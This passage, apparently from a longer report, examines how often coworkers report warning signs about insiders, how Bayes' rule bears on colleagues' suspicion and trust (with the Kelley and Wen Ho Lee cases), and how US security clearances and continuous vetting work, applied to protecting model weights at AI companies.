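Nobody knows how often coworkers knew something relevant, so the table can't separate silent coworkers from those with nothing to say. The first row therefore doesn't show that coworkers conceal 97% or more of what they know. The people under investigation had all passed an earlier check, and there was presumably nothing to report about most of them. If coworkers knew something relevant in 5% of cases, a figure of 1% would mean that they mentioned it a fifth of the time, and a figure of 3% that they mentioned it more than half the time.

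The figures for former spouses suggest that there was more to find, but they probably exaggerate how much. Investigators spoke to a former spouse in a very small share of cases, and people who have divorced may have more debts and drinking problems than others. Former spouses also know about the person's finances and may be eager to discuss them.

The second set of files avoids the main difficulty, because everyone in it had a problem serious enough that they lost their clearance. In 864 revocations from fiscal year 1998, coworkers supplied about 1% or less of the damaging information. Supervisors supplied 13% of it for military personnel and 4% to 5% for civilians and contractors. The employees themselves supplied 16% to 19%.

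This is better evidence of silence, but it still isn't a reporting rate. The percentages are shares of all the information in the files, and police forces, creditors and drug-testing laboratories routinely produce a lot of it. Some of the problems would have been invisible at work. If a coworker confided in a supervisor, that information may also have been counted as the supervisor's.

Security managers had noticed the same difference between supervisors and coworkers. In an earlier survey, they rated how willing each group was to report on a scale from 1 to 10. Supervisors averaged 5.8 and coworkers 3.2. The managers rated the usefulness of coworkers' information higher, at 5.7.

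### Reasons for keeping quiet

The employees in the focus groups did not object to the duty to report, and most said they would report a stolen document or a colleague who pulled a knife in the car park. They were much less willing to report drinking, debt, marital trouble or mental illness, which the rules also covered. One supervisor guessed that for every reported case of drinking or emotional trouble, a hundred went unreported.

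Colleagues stayed silent partly out of loyalty. The psychologist Theodore Sarbin, who reviewed the research for PERSEREC, argued that people learn from childhood that informing on their peers is a serious moral wrong. He thought a government directive was unlikely to overcome this. He expected politeness to have much the same effect in large offices where people barely know each other, since it is rude to comment on how somebody spends their money.

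People also worried about what a report would do to the colleague. "With Security, it's the death penalty!" one supervisor joked. An employee who lost a clearance could also lose their job, whereas human resources had milder penalties available. Supervisors therefore took personal problems to human resources or dealt with them privately. A colleague at an AI company may have even more to lose, because dismissal can mean losing shares worth more than several years' salary.

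Reporting a colleague also carried a personal risk. Several employees said that word somehow got out about who had done it. One supervisor described how hard it had been to tell an investigator that a woman at her workplace should not have a clearance. The authorities dismissed her concern, but it seemed justified when the woman had a breakdown not long afterwards. Being ignored had discouraged the supervisor, who said she would think two or three times before doing anything like it again.

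Many participants did not know what to report. In its rules, the Defense Department listed 13 broad categories, from allegiance and foreign influence to sexual behaviour and alcohol, and told coworkers to pass on information "with potentially serious security significance". Some employees were unsure whether to go to their supervisor or the security manager, and some did not know a security manager existed.

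Finally, participants could not see what a colleague's private troubles had to do with espionage. One described a coworker who reeked of alcohol in the lift. Everybody knew about him and managers had already disciplined him, but the participants regarded drinking as a personal matter. This was reasonable, since most heavy drinkers never betray anyone. Sarbin also cited research going back to the 1920s as evidence against the idea that bad conduct in one part of life reveals a general flaw of character. Some of the failure to report in the government's figures therefore probably reflects good judgement, because a colleague going through a divorce, for example, is almost never a spy.

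Failing to report a colleague does more harm when the act itself is alarming, as Whitworth's copying was. In a review of whistleblowing studies for PERSEREC, Robert Giacalone found that people are less likely to report somebody they depend on. This is a particular problem for AI companies, where a training run may rely on one or two engineers who understand a crucial piece of software. The teammates of these engineers are best able to recognise tampering, but they would also suffer most if one of them were suddenly gone.

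### What people say and what they do

In public opinion surveys that Wood and Marshall-Mies cite, about four-fifths of Americans said they would report a coworker who broke security rules. Half of those would do so immediately, while the other half would first ask the coworker to stop and report them only if they continued. That warning would give an insider time to hide the evidence.

Actual reporting is lower, but it varies widely with the seriousness of the act. In 1992 the US Merit Systems Protection Board, which protects federal employees from unfair treatment, surveyed 13,432 of them anonymously. It asked what wrongdoing they had seen in the previous year and whether they had told anyone other than friends, relatives and coworkers.

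| What the employee saw | Number who saw it | Share who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague exploiting a government post for private gain | 281 | 35% |
| Stealing of government equipment or other property | 140 | 37% |
| Stealing of government money | 47 | 53% |
| A colleague taking a bribe or kickback | 23 | 78% |

The last figure rests on only about 18 people who reported a bribe, and all four rely on employees' accounts of their own conduct, which are probably too favorable. The trend is still believable, and it fits what the focus groups said. It also suggests that employees would be more likely to report a colleague they saw copying model weights to a private drive than one they saw looking miserable.

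In 2020, psychologists at MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, tested whether employees would actually report a suspicious approach. Posing as a recruiter with ties to a foreign adversary, they sent LinkedIn messages to 300 randomly chosen employees of a medium-sized company near Washington. They based the three messages on ones that real adversaries had used, and each went further than the one before. According to MITRE's *Economic Espionage*, at most 39% of the employees reported the approach. A later MITRE paper, *Employee risk recognition and reporting of malicious elicitations* (2024), puts the figure at 35%.

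The psychologists then invited employees who had reported and employees who had not to an hour-long interval interview that included a 109-item questionnaire. The two groups differed in their attitudes and intentions as well as their behaviour, so the failure to report was not purely due to circumstances such as a busy week.

This experiment tested an easier decision than the one a worried coworker faces. The recruiter was a stranger, so employees had no friend to protect and no teammate who might retaliate. The messages also left little doubt that something was wrong. If fewer than four in ten employees reported a stranger, it seems unlikely that more would report a friend for something ambiguous. On the other hand, an unwanted LinkedIn message is easier to overlook or forget than the sight of a colleague photographing a screen, and some employees may have ignored or deleted the message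 without thinking about security.

The experiment is also directly relevant to insiders recruited after joining. Whenever an employee reports a recruitment attempt, the company can warn the others, including anyone tempted to reply.

People may say they would report a coworker and then not do it partly because they have mixed feelings. In *The pull to do nothing would be strong*, Holden, Munro and colleagues (2025) interviewed people at 16 financial services organisations about reporting a coworker whose behaviour suggested an insider threat. Some participants said both that they would report and that they probably wouldn't. Employees wanted to report such behaviour, but not if doing so would hurt them. The interviews were open-ended and explored attitudes, so they don't measure how often bank employees report anyone. They do suggest that a company shouldn't rely heavily on a staff survey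 in which everyone promises to speak up.

The chance that a coworker reports a warning sign depends on the behaviour, so estimating how often warning signs lead to arrest takes more than one reporting rate. Only a few per cent of coworkers may report drinking, debts or low spirits, while well over half may report a plainly forbidden act. Most of what colleagues see of a careful insider will fall between these, and MITRE's 35% to 39% is a reasonable, perhaps generous, guess at how often they would report it.

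### Jack Teixeira's unit

Jack Teixeira, an airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, maintained computer networks for an intelligence wing on Cape Cod. The job gave him access to top-secret systems but did not require him to read the intelligence on them. He read it anyway and shared it, including material about the war in Ukraine, with other users of the chat service Discord. The FBI arrested him in April 2023, when he was 21, and a judge later sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

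His unit had seen part of this. According to memos that prosecutors filed in court, a member of the unit saw him take notes on classified intelligence in September 2022 and put a note in his pocket. Superiors told him to stop taking notes. In October he asked very specific questions at a briefing, and his superiors ordered him to stop his "deep dives" into intelligence. The following January a sergeant saw him looking at intelligence unrelated to his job. Supervisors recorded all three episodes in writing, yet he kept his access.

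The U.S. Air Force's *Results of Investigation into A1C Texiera’s Unit following unauthorized disclosure* describes the inspector general's investigation of the unit and organisations outside it, which was separate from the criminal case. People in the unit knew that Teixeira was seeking out intelligence and failed to take proper action, but the inspector general found no evidence that his supervisors knew he was leaking it (Stars and Stripes, 2023). A few people in the unit knew of as many as four incidents and deliberately withheld the full details from security officials because they feared the officials would overreact.

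Supervisors had told PERSEREC's researchers almost exactly the same thing twenty years earlier, but about drinking and divorce. Teixeira's supervisors applied the same reasoning to him when he repeatedly broke rules about secrets. They seem to have seen him as an overeager young man rather than a leaker. The unit had made that mistake easier by inviting technicians to intelligence briefings so that they would understand why their work mattered, which made it less clear what they were allowed to know.

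The inspector general concluded that a full report would probably have led security officials to restrict Teixeira's access, and would have shortened the leaks by several months. The inspector general had the benefit of hindsight, but restricting his access would have been easy, because officials didn't have to prove Teixeira was a spy to keep him away from documents he didn't need.

The case also shows why having several witnesses may help less than one would hope. Colleagues in the same unit do not decide independently whether to report. They hear each other's explanations, share a boss and have the same opinion of the security office, so if one of them stays silent the others probably will too. If three colleagues each had a 39% chance of reporting and decided independently, the chance that at least one would report would be 77% (1 − 0.61³). Because colleagues influence each other, the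 actual chance is probably lower.

WBUR (2023) reported that the Air Force disciplined 15 people, including by removing some from command. An AI company could easily repeat the unit's mistake. A manager who finds an engineer opening model files outside their own project might speak to them privately, note it for the next performance review, and never tell anyone in security. Six months later, a different manager might do the same.

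### What gets more people to report

Wood and Marshall-Mies concluded that the government was asking people to report too much. They recommended requiring everyone to report a short list of plainly dangerous acts and leaving personal troubles to supervisors and counselling services. PERSEREC then drew up such a list. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Personnel Security for Industry & Academia* now offers it to companies and universities, and describes the behaviours on it as serious and needing little or no speculation.

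An AI company's list of reportable behaviors might include copying weights to an unapproved machine, using another person's login, switching off logging, evading review of changes to training code, and asking a teammate to scan one's badge. The last item would have applied to the Google employee who allegedly scanned Linwei Ding's badge while he was in China. The list should leave out opinions about AI risk, because they are poor evidence and because staff who think the company is collecting names of dissenters will stop talking to the security office about anything.

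The evidence that a short list of what to report increases reporting is reasonable but indirect. Employees in the focus groups asked for one, and people in the federal survey reported serious acts much more often than minor ones. However, Wood and Marshall-Mies had no counts of reports to test their prediction. A list would also have left out the meeting whose timing made a colleague suspicious of Ana Montes. A company therefore also needs to give employees somewhere to take vague worries, without requiring them to report those worries.

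Training has the strongest evidence, because MITRE tested it in a randomised trial. In *Employee risk recognition and reporting of malicious elicitations*, 72 MITRE employees read slides about strangers who use friendly conversation to extract sensitive information. Half then received practice messages for about five weeks, some malicious and some harmless, with feedback on which ones they should have reported. Over the next 12 months, when both groups thought the study was over, the researchers sent everyone more test messages.

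| | Slides only | Slides and practice |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious messages reported (hit rate) | 31.0% | 54.7% |
| Harmless messages reported (false-alarm rate) | 8.5% | 18.2% |

The improvement took little effort and showed no clear sign of fading over the year. But practice also doubled the false-alarm rate. Without it, employees were 3.6 times as likely to report a malicious message as a harmless one (31.0 / 8.5), and with it they were 3.0 times as likely (54.7 / 18.2). So the security office heard about more of the real threats, but each report was, if anything, slightly weaker evidence of one. That tradeoff is worthwhile when checking a report means reading an email, but less so when the report concerns a colleague, who may suffer from a false accusation.

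The trial has other limits. The participants were volunteers at an organisation that does national security work, and the messages came from strangers. Nobody has shown that the same training would make an engineer report a teammate. People who had worked at MITRE longer also reported fewer of the malicious messages, which is discouraging for anyone who relies on experienced staff.

Confidentiality addresses a realistic fear of retaliation. About two-fifths of the federal employees who reported wrongdoing in the 1992 survey said they had suffered retaliation or been threatened with it. Wood and Marshall-Mies recommended that only security managers should know who had made a report, if the person asked for this. Companies with such an arrangement said it increased reports of suspicious incidents, according to a summary of interviews with 13 organisations published by NIST, the US standards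 agency, but this was their own impression, without figures.

Federal surveys offer a little more support for the idea that protecting whistleblowers encourages reporting. The share of witnesses who reported fraud, waste or abuse rose from 30% to 50% between 1983 and 1992, and Congress passed a law protecting whistleblowers in 1989. But agencies were also encouraging staff to point out problems then, so the law may explain only part of the increase. Even with legal protection, confidentiality is harder to keep in a small team. If only four people can see a training run, an engineer under investigation can usually guess which of the other three reported them.

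Employees also wanted to hear what had happened to their reports. One coworker said that even an email confirming that security had received the information would help. Another said morale suffered when nobody learned whether a complaint had been groundless or ignored. This evidence is weak because it comes from focus groups, but acknowledging a report takes almost no effort. Telling the reporter the outcome is harder, because the person they reported has a right to privacy and may be innocent. A company could say that it has finished looking into the matter without saying what it found.

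Colleagues who now keep quiet about a coworker's personal troubles might report them if the response were help instead of punishment. Managers at about a third of the organisations in the PERSEREC study wanted to move towards this approach. The convicted spy Jeffrey Carney also supported it, saying from prison that he might have stopped, at least for a while, if somebody had told a supervisor that he wasn't coping, though he had obvious reasons to say so. No comparison shows that workplaces offering help receive more reports or have fewer untrustworthy insiders. The case for the idea is mainly that it removes colleagues' best reason for staying silent, which is that a report could get a coworker punished.

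Help has to come with some control over access, though. By Carney's account, his supervisors recommended counselling but left him with access to the secrets. A company could move a struggling engineer for a month or two to work that doesn't involve weights, on full pay and with a promise of return. If that were the usual result of a report, colleagues would find it easier to report someone, and the company would be safer in the rare case where the engineer's trouble was something worse.

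It may be better to concentrate on supervisors, since they already report more than coworkers do. When PERSEREC returned to the subject in 2019, it reviewed the literature and interviewed experts, who recommended clearer rules, training based on realistic scenarios, and better relations between supervisors and security managers. Some also thought the existing system did too little to hold people accountable for failing to report. The Air Force punished people for this after the Teixeira leaks, but such punishment could teach people to claim that they never noticed anything.

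The same PERSEREC report examined a set of British assessment tools that supervisors can use to raise early concerns about an employee. It judged them unsuitable for use on everyone with a clearance but an excellent model for people in high-risk positions. That suits an AI company quite well, because it could sensibly ask managers to assess the few hundred employees who can copy or alter its best model for signs of trouble, but not thousands of employees.

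The Carleton team gave similar advice. According to WaterISAC's *In-Depth Research Report Examines the Barriers for Insider Threat Reporting* (2024), a summary for water utilities, the advice included clear and consistent policies, continuing training, and leaders who give employees incentives to report. Incentives are the most doubtful of these, because rewarding reports could produce many more about innocent people. Removing the penalties for reporting seems safer.

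Whichever of these a company tries, it should count the results, which none of the 20 agencies did. It could record how many reports arrive, who makes them and what they lead to, and occasionally run staged tests like MITRE's. Otherwise it couldn't tell whether it gets few reports because the staff are trustworthy or because they don't trust the people who receive the reports.

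## How far a colleague's suspicion or trust changes the odds

If an engineer does report a teammate for behaving strangely, the security office has to judge how likely the teammate is to be an untrustworthy insider. To do that, it needs to know how often people who behave strangely turn out to be untrustworthy. Researchers have mostly studied how often known untrustworthy insiders behaved strangely, which is usually a far higher figure.

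### Working backwards from known insiders

In each sabotage case, Keeney and colleagues traced events back from the damage to the moment when the insider first had the idea. They found that four in five saboteurs had behaved in ways that worried other people. Tracing events back is a sensible way to learn how an attack develops, but an equally thorough search through two years of an ordinary technician's life would also turn up quarrels and late arrivals, and nobody carries out such searches on people who committed no sabotage.

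The sample is also subject to selection bias, because it includes only insiders whose attacks were noticed. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2005) raised this objection in *Insider Threats*, adding that a disrupted network is far more noticeable than a theft. Keeney and colleagues acknowledge that their cases may not be representative. If 80% of caught insiders showed a warning sign but only 40% of uncaught ones did, and the two groups were the same size, the figure for all insiders in both groups would be 60%.

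Because of hindsight bias, people who know how a case ended tend to think the signs were clearer than they were. After an arrest, coworkers remember the spy's odd remarks and forget the equally odd remarks of everyone else. David Szady, who ran the FBI investigation that eventually caught Robert Hanssen, made this point in his own defence in CBS News' *To Catch A Spy*. He asked whether investigators would have had a spy on their hands if they had known only that Hanssen had hacked into a computer, or had paid $75,000 for a home improvement.

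Szady had an obvious interest in the answer, but the question is fair. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General similarly thought that Hanssen's security breaches did not necessarily show that he was a spy. It concluded that they did show he was unfit to handle sensitive information, and the FBI could have acted on that without deciding whether he was a spy.

The remedy for both biases is to assess insiders and ordinary employees in the same way, ideally without telling the assessors who is who. Few such comparisons exist. In early pilot work, known insiders scored higher on average than other employees on a scale of risk factors. But a security office can't work out from a difference in averages how many innocent people would score as high as an insider, and nobody seems to have published a false-alarm rate for coworkers' suspicions.

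### Bayes' rule with assumed figures

Every number in this example is an assumption. Suppose 2,000 people have access to model weights or training, and two of them are insiders. (A single company may have only a few hundred such people, but at the same rate the example would involve a fraction of an insider.) Suppose also that colleagues suspect 30% of insiders and 2% of innocent people. On average, they would suspect 0.6 insiders and about 40 innocent people, so the chance that a suspected person is an insider is 0.6 / 40.6, or about 1.5%.

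Bayes' rule gives the same answer for any base rate b, hit rate h and false-alarm rate f:

P(insider, if suspected) = h × b / (h × b + f × (1 − b))

For somebody whom no colleague suspects, 1 − h replaces h and 1 − f replaces f:

P(insider, if not suspected) = (1 − h) × b / ((1 − h) × b + (1 − f) × (1 − b))

With the assumed figures, this comes to about 0.07%, compared with 0.10% before anyone asked the colleagues.

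In this example, suspicion multiplies the odds that someone is an insider by 15 (0.30 / 0.02). That is good enough evidence to justify an hour checking the person's access logs, but not an accusation, because more than 98% of the people under suspicion are innocent. A colleague's trust multiplies the odds by only 0.71 (0.70 / 0.98), since colleagues trust nearly everybody, including 1.4 of the two insiders. Even a whole team vouching for an engineer is therefore very weak evidence for exempting her from a security rule.

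The next table keeps the false-alarm rate at 2% and varies the other two figures.

| Base rate | Hit rate | Chance of being an insider, if suspected | Chance of being an insider, if not suspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30% | 0.15% | 0.007% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 0.45% | 0.001% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 30% | 1.5% | 0.07% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 4.3% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 100 | 30% | 13% | 0.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 31% | 0.1% |

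A colleague's trust would become informative if colleagues noticed 90% of insiders, but the espionage and sabotage cases give no reason to expect that. Suspicion would become more informative with a lower false-alarm rate than with a higher hit rate. If one person in 1,000 is an insider, the hit rate is 30% and the false-alarm rate is 2%, a suspect has a 1.5% chance of being an insider. Raising the hit rate to 90% increases that chance to 4.3%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.2% instead increases it to 13%.

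Specific acts deserve more weight than general unease. Hanssen repeatedly searched the FBI's case files for his own name, his home address and the places where he exchanged packages with the Russians. Hardly any innocent agent would have done that, so a single report of it would have been stronger evidence than a dozen complaints about his manner.

The US Army offers a real example of the same arithmetic, though for violence rather than betrayal. *Predicting Violent Behavior: Collectively vs. Individually* discusses a statistical model that ranked soldiers by their risk of committing a violent crime. The riskiest 5% included 2,020 of the 5,771 soldiers who went on to commit one, a hit rate of 35%. But 46,732 of the 48,752 soldiers in that top group, or 96%, did not. (The paper calls this 96% a false-alarm rate, but the share of innocent soldiers whom the model flagged was only about 5%.)

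In a later group of 43,248 soldiers, only 16 committed a violent crime. The model flagged eight of them (50%), a higher share than before, but it also flagged more than 2,100 other soldiers. The chance that a flagged soldier was an offender fell from about 4% to less than 0.4% because the crime was so much rarer.

### Ten colleagues who saw the same things

Suppose that ten colleagues all trust the same person, that their judgements are independent, and that each colleague has the hit rate and false-alarm rate from the example. Their trust would multiply the odds that the person is an insider by 0.71 ten times, lowering the chance from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 29,000.

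But colleagues on the same team rarely judge independently. Hanssen's coworkers all saw the same devout family man, and none could see the KGB cash, as much as $100,000, that he kept in a gym bag in his bedroom closet. Another ten coworkers would have learned nothing new about him, so in a case like his the chance stays at about 0.07%. The true value is probably between the two figures, and closer to 0.07% for a small team that spends all day together.

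A company learns more from people who see different things. For example, a code reviewer may know about an odd change to a training script, while a teammate knows that the engineer was supposed to be on holiday that week. But if five people report the same engineer after hearing the same rumour, the security office has only one piece of evidence.

### How many insiders there might be

Taylor and Snow estimated that fewer than 0.001% of people with access to American secrets ever commit treason. They based this on the 1980s, when about three million people held clearances and prosecutors charged about 30 with espionage. At that rate of roughly one in 100,000, a group of 2,000 people would have only about a 2% chance of including even one untrustworthy insider, and a person under suspicion would have about a 0.015% chance of being one.

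However, the estimate leaves out uncaught spies. Aldrich Ames, Hanssen and Ana Montes were all spying in the 1980s, but the government did not charge any of them until 1994 or later. Staff turnover causes a smaller error in the other direction, because it means more than three million people must have held clearances over the decade.

The base rate at an AI company could be much higher. Many of those three million people presumably knew nothing that a foreign service would pay much for, whereas a few hundred people at a leading AI company can access model weights that several governments would like to have. That is few enough for an intelligence service to study each person individually. Taylor and Snow counted only people charged with spying, while an AI company also has to worry about leakers, saboteurs and staff who take files to a rival. Good salaries may lower the rate somewhat, since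 debt was a common problem among the spies.

The example's figure of one in 1,000 is about a hundred times Taylor and Snow's estimate. One in 1,000 seems plausible for a heavily targeted company, but so do figures several times higher or lower.

A suspected colleague is much more likely to be guilty once a company knows that something has leaked and who could have leaked it. In March 1993, a joint CIA and FBI team investigating the loss of Soviet sources in 1985 and 1986 listed 40 CIA employees, including Ames, who had had access to the betrayed operations. If exactly one person on such a list is guilty, each has a 1 in 40 chance of being that person. A suspicion as strong as the one in the example raises that chance to 28%.

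This works only if the culprit is on the list. The team made no comparable list of FBI employees, although Hanssen had betrayed some of the same sources.

### Brian Kelley

The FBI spent years pursuing Brian Kelley, an innocent undercover CIA officer, in Hanssen's place. Kelley had uncovered the case against Felix Bloch, an American diplomat suspected of spying for Moscow, and somebody had warned the Russians before the FBI could catch Bloch spying. Kelley told CBS News that only about seven people at the CIA had known about the case, and that investigators had ruled out the other six. The inspector general considered Kelley an understandable first choice of suspect given what the FBI knew at the time, but the leak had come from Hanssen, who worked at the FBI.

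The investigators then tested Kelley in ways that could only count against him. They gave him a polygraph under a pretext, and he passed. According to his lawyer, they decided he was an "ice man" who could beat the machine. An FBI agent posing as a Russian officer came to his door and offered to help him flee the country. Kelley reported the visit to the FBI the next morning, and his lawyer says the investigators took this as proof that he had seen through the trick. They also found a map of a local park marked with his jogging routes, and thought it showed where he left packages for the Russians.

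Under Bayes' rule, a test's pass and fail results can't both raise the probability of guilt. If failing the polygraph would have counted against Kelley, passing it had to count in his favour, even if only slightly because polygraphs make many mistakes. Reporting the fake Russian should have counted for more, because the FBI would have wanted a loyal officer to do that.

On 18 August 1999, FBI agents questioned Kelley for four hours, according to The Washington Times (2011). He told them: "Your facts are wrong. Your conclusions are wrong. Your underlying hypothesis is wrong." His lawyer said agents told his sisters, daughters and friends that he worked for the Russian government. The CIA suspended him on full pay, and he spent the next year and a half at home.

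CBS News found that eight of the roughly 25 investigators had believed Kelley. Several senior FBI managers also doubted that he was a spy, according to the inspector general, but managers often deferred to the agents working on the case. The FBI's 70-page report to the Justice Department presented Kelley as a spy without mentioning any doubts.

The mistake also protected Hanssen. While searching for the mole, the FBI did not open even a preliminary inquiry into any of its own employees. In the spring of 1999 Hanssen found the investigation in the FBI's computer system and saw that it targeted someone else. He resumed spying that year. The FBI identified him only after it obtained a Russian intelligence file with a recording of the spy's voice, which someone at the bureau recognised as his.

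### Wen Ho Lee

Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born American citizen, worked at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. In 1995 the Energy Department, which oversaw the laboratory, began an inquiry into how China had obtained secret information about the W-88 warhead. The federal prosecutor Randy Bellows later found in *The Department of Energy's Administrative Inquiry* that the inquiry should have been a "sieve" that produced a number of suspects, but it became a "funnel" from which only Lee and his wife emerged.

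Bellows thought there were good reasons to investigate Lee. Lee had access to secrets and had met Chinese nuclear scientists on two trips to China, and the FBI had already opened a preliminary inquiry into him. But the Energy Department reported a much greater loss of information than its own experts had found. Its investigators also ruled out an entire national laboratory because one question was misunderstood. The FBI accepted the department's choice of suspect without checking it. An FBI official who reviewed the case later thought there "could easily be three hundred suspects".

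Lee's name came up at least four times between June 1995 and February 1996, in a note, a telephone call and two conversations. Bellows traced these mentions mainly to two facts, the existing FBI inquiry and Lee's connection with somebody else, though they could have looked like several people independently pointing to the same man. He said of the wider investigation that the government had spent "years investigating the wrong crime" (quoted by the Federation of American Scientists [FAS], 2001).

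In December 1999 prosecutors charged Lee with mishandling nuclear weapons information, but never with espionage. The government then held him in solitary confinement for nine months. The Congressional Research Service (2000) reported that the search for the source of the leak had meanwhile moved largely to the Pentagon and its contractors. In September 2000 Lee pleaded guilty to one of the 59 counts. ABC News' *Wen Ho Lee Freed After Guilty Plea* reported that the judge apologised to him for the "unfair manner" of his detention.

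Lee's innocence is less clear than Kelley's. Attorney General Janet Reno said that he had downloaded large volumes of nuclear secrets to an unsecured network and had not explained what he did with the tapes he made of them (Los Angeles Times, *Clinton Criticizes Justice Dept. Over Wen Ho Lee Case*). A statement in the Congressional Record (2001) said that, because of the FBI's poor work, nobody would ever know beyond reasonable doubt whether he was a spy.

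An early check of the computer use of a few dozen people with access might have been better for everyone. It might have uncovered Lee's copying, which was a real breach whether or not he was a spy, and it would have kept investigators from settling on him as the suspect in the loss of the warhead secrets.

### Suspicion of foreign-born staff

Many people, including Robert Vrooman, the former head of counterintelligence at Los Alamos, believed that investigators had chosen Lee because of his ethnicity. Bellows found no evidence of racial bias. The investigators had not assembled separate files on Chinese Americans, and nine of the 20 people they listed at another weapons laboratory were born in the United States. Lee's supporters rejected this finding because a federal prosecutor had written the report, according to Fox News' *Supporters of Wen Ho Lee Blast Federal Report*.

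Bellows found that an investigative plan from June 1995 proposed starting with American citizens of Chinese heritage, on the grounds that China preferred to recruit them as spies. He stressed that nobody had carried out the plan.

Ancestry would be poor evidence about any individual even if the belief behind that plan were right. Suppose that 800 of the 2,000 people in the earlier example have family ties to a country that spies heavily on AI companies, and that 80% of insiders come from this group. The group would contain 1.6 insiders on average, so each member would have a 0.2% chance of being one. This is only twice the average for all 2,000 people, and far below the 1.5% for someone whom a colleague suspects.

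Prejudice also makes colleagues' reports less informative. Suppose coworkers suspect 30% of untrustworthy insiders in every group, but also 4% of innocent foreign-born staff and only 1% of other innocent staff. A report would then multiply the odds that a foreign-born engineer is untrustworthy by 7.5, and the odds for anyone else by 30. A security office that knew this would need more evidence before acting on a report about a foreign-born engineer, but a prejudiced office would require less.

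The error can also reinforce itself. If investigators look mainly at Chinese-born staff, most of the violations they find will involve those staff, which will seem to justify the focus. Discrimination law also limits what a company may do with such beliefs, and an AI company that treated foreign birth as a warning sign would alienate many of the researchers whose reports it most needs.

### Checking without accusing

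The usual reply to cases like Kelley's and Lee's is that a company can look into a suspicion carefully without accusing anyone. The arithmetic supports this. Suppose that the security office reviews the logs of the 40 innocent people and 0.6 insiders under suspicion, and that it finds unexplained copying by 80% of the insiders and 1% of the innocent people. That leaves about 0.5 insiders and 0.4 innocent people, so anyone still under suspicion has a roughly even chance of being an insider. At that point, the company has good reason to restrict the person's access and ask questions. The other 40 or so people need never know that anyone checked. (The office would still miss about 1.5 of the two insiders, mostly because no colleague suspected them in the first place.)

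The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reached a similar view about violence in its 2012 report *Predicting Violent Behavior*. It said coworkers were probably "the most sensitive sensors" of troubling behaviour, but warned that lists of warning signs, when used by untrained people, can produce many false alarms, stigmatise people and make staff reluctant to report. It recommended teaching coworkers a few concrete questions, such as whether a person is trying to get a weapon that the situation doesn't call for, and leaving the assessment to trained professionals. An AI company could similarly ask whether an engineer is seeking access that their work doesn't require.

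Careful checks can still go wrong. The investigation of Kelley also began in secret, and it grew as each result failed to clear him. Before opening an inquiry, a security office could write down which findings would end it and arrange for someone outside the team to review the case after a fixed period. The office should also keep looking at other people who had the same access.

Even a discreet check can hurt someone if colleagues find out, because they may assume that security had a reason for it. The best protection is probably to review everyone's logs from time to time, so that being checked isn't a sign of suspicion.

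## Background checks, security clearances and polygraphs

Vetting means checking a person's identity, history and circumstances before granting them access. It is more deliberate than the way colleagues form opinions of each other, which depends on what they happen to see at work. Investigators can look at records that coworkers never see, and they have no friendship to protect. The best-documented example is the US security clearance, which people generally need before they can handle government secrets. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which conducts most clearance investigations, carried out 426,400 for Secret clearances and 142,800 for Top Secret clearances in fiscal year 2025, according to *An Update on DOD's Struggling Background Check System* (Overbaugh, 2026).

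### From questionnaire to decision

The applicant fills in a long questionnaire about homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, travel, debts, drug use and arrests. Much of it covers the previous seven to ten years, and lying on it is a crime. Investigators then compare the answers with records, including FBI fingerprint files, credit reports and court papers. A Secret investigation may end there if nothing looks wrong. For Top Secret, investigators also interview the applicant and people who know them. In *[Fireside Chat] Control & Computer Security*, a conversation with the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, the former FBI agent Steve Kelly describes investigators knocking on neighbours' doors and sometimes looking as far back as the applicant's eighteenth birthday. Coworkers rarely tell investigators anything useful.

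Between April and June 2026, investigations took an average of 82 days for high-risk positions, which include Top Secret ones, and 57 days for moderate-risk positions, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees vetting across the government. These averages may be rough, because Congress's auditors at the GAO have found the government's data on clearance times too unreliable for proper oversight. About 80% of new workers start before the result, on a preliminary decision based on quick checks, according to the council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), although only about half of agencies supplied data.

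An official called an adjudicator then weighs the findings under 13 guidelines. Three concern loyalty: allegiance to the United States, foreign influence and foreign preference. Seven concern the applicant's life and habits: sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions and crime. The last three cover the handling of protected information, outside activities and computer use. Each guideline lists circumstances that can excuse a problem. For example, an adjudicator may overlook a debt that came from a medical emergency if the applicant is paying it off.

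The director of the Pentagon's clearance appeals office told a government advisory committee that 98% of applications and reinvestigations end favourably, according to the committee's minutes (NISPPAC (2026)). Before the government can refuse or revoke a contractor's clearance, it has to give its reasons in a written statement. Over the previous year, the office had reviewed 1,024 of these statements and rejected 90 as factually or legally inaccurate. Trained officials with a full investigation file therefore made a significant error in about one case in eleven, which is a good argument for giving accused employees a chance to reply.

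### Continuous vetting

Until recently, the government repeated the investigation every five years for Top Secret clearances and every ten for Secret clearances, as the Department of War (formerly the Defense Department) explained in 2021. At the end of June 2026, DCSA stopped offering these periodic reinvestigations, with a few exceptions. It now relies on continuous vetting, which uses automated record checks for as long as a person has access. Contractors must still update their questionnaire every five years, according to DCSA (2026).

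DCSA (2022) describes a process that starts when a criminal, financial, terrorism or public-records database produces an alert about a clearance holder. Staff check that the alert is valid and worth pursuing, investigators gather the facts, and adjudicators decide whether to uphold, suspend or revoke the clearance. In April 2026 DCSA began enrolling contractors in Rap Back, an FBI service that uses stored fingerprints to report new arrests.

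By June 2026 the government had enrolled 78% of the people it intends to cover. That September, DCSA said about a quarter of its enrolled population worked for private contractors. ExecutiveGov put the number of these contractor employees at 948,000, and ClearanceJobs put it at 984,000. Enrolment has been slower among federal workers in positions of public trust that don't involve national security. Defense One (2025) quoted DCSA's director as confident that all of them would be enrolled by the end of that fiscal year, but in June 2026 the figure was 54%.

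The most detailed figures on what the system finds cover its early version. DCSA (2021) counted about 44,000 valid alerts, of which about 19,000 (43%) contained information that nobody had already reported. The alerts came 7 years and 1 month before the next reinvestigation was due for people with Secret clearances, and 2 years and 7 months before for people with Top Secret clearances.

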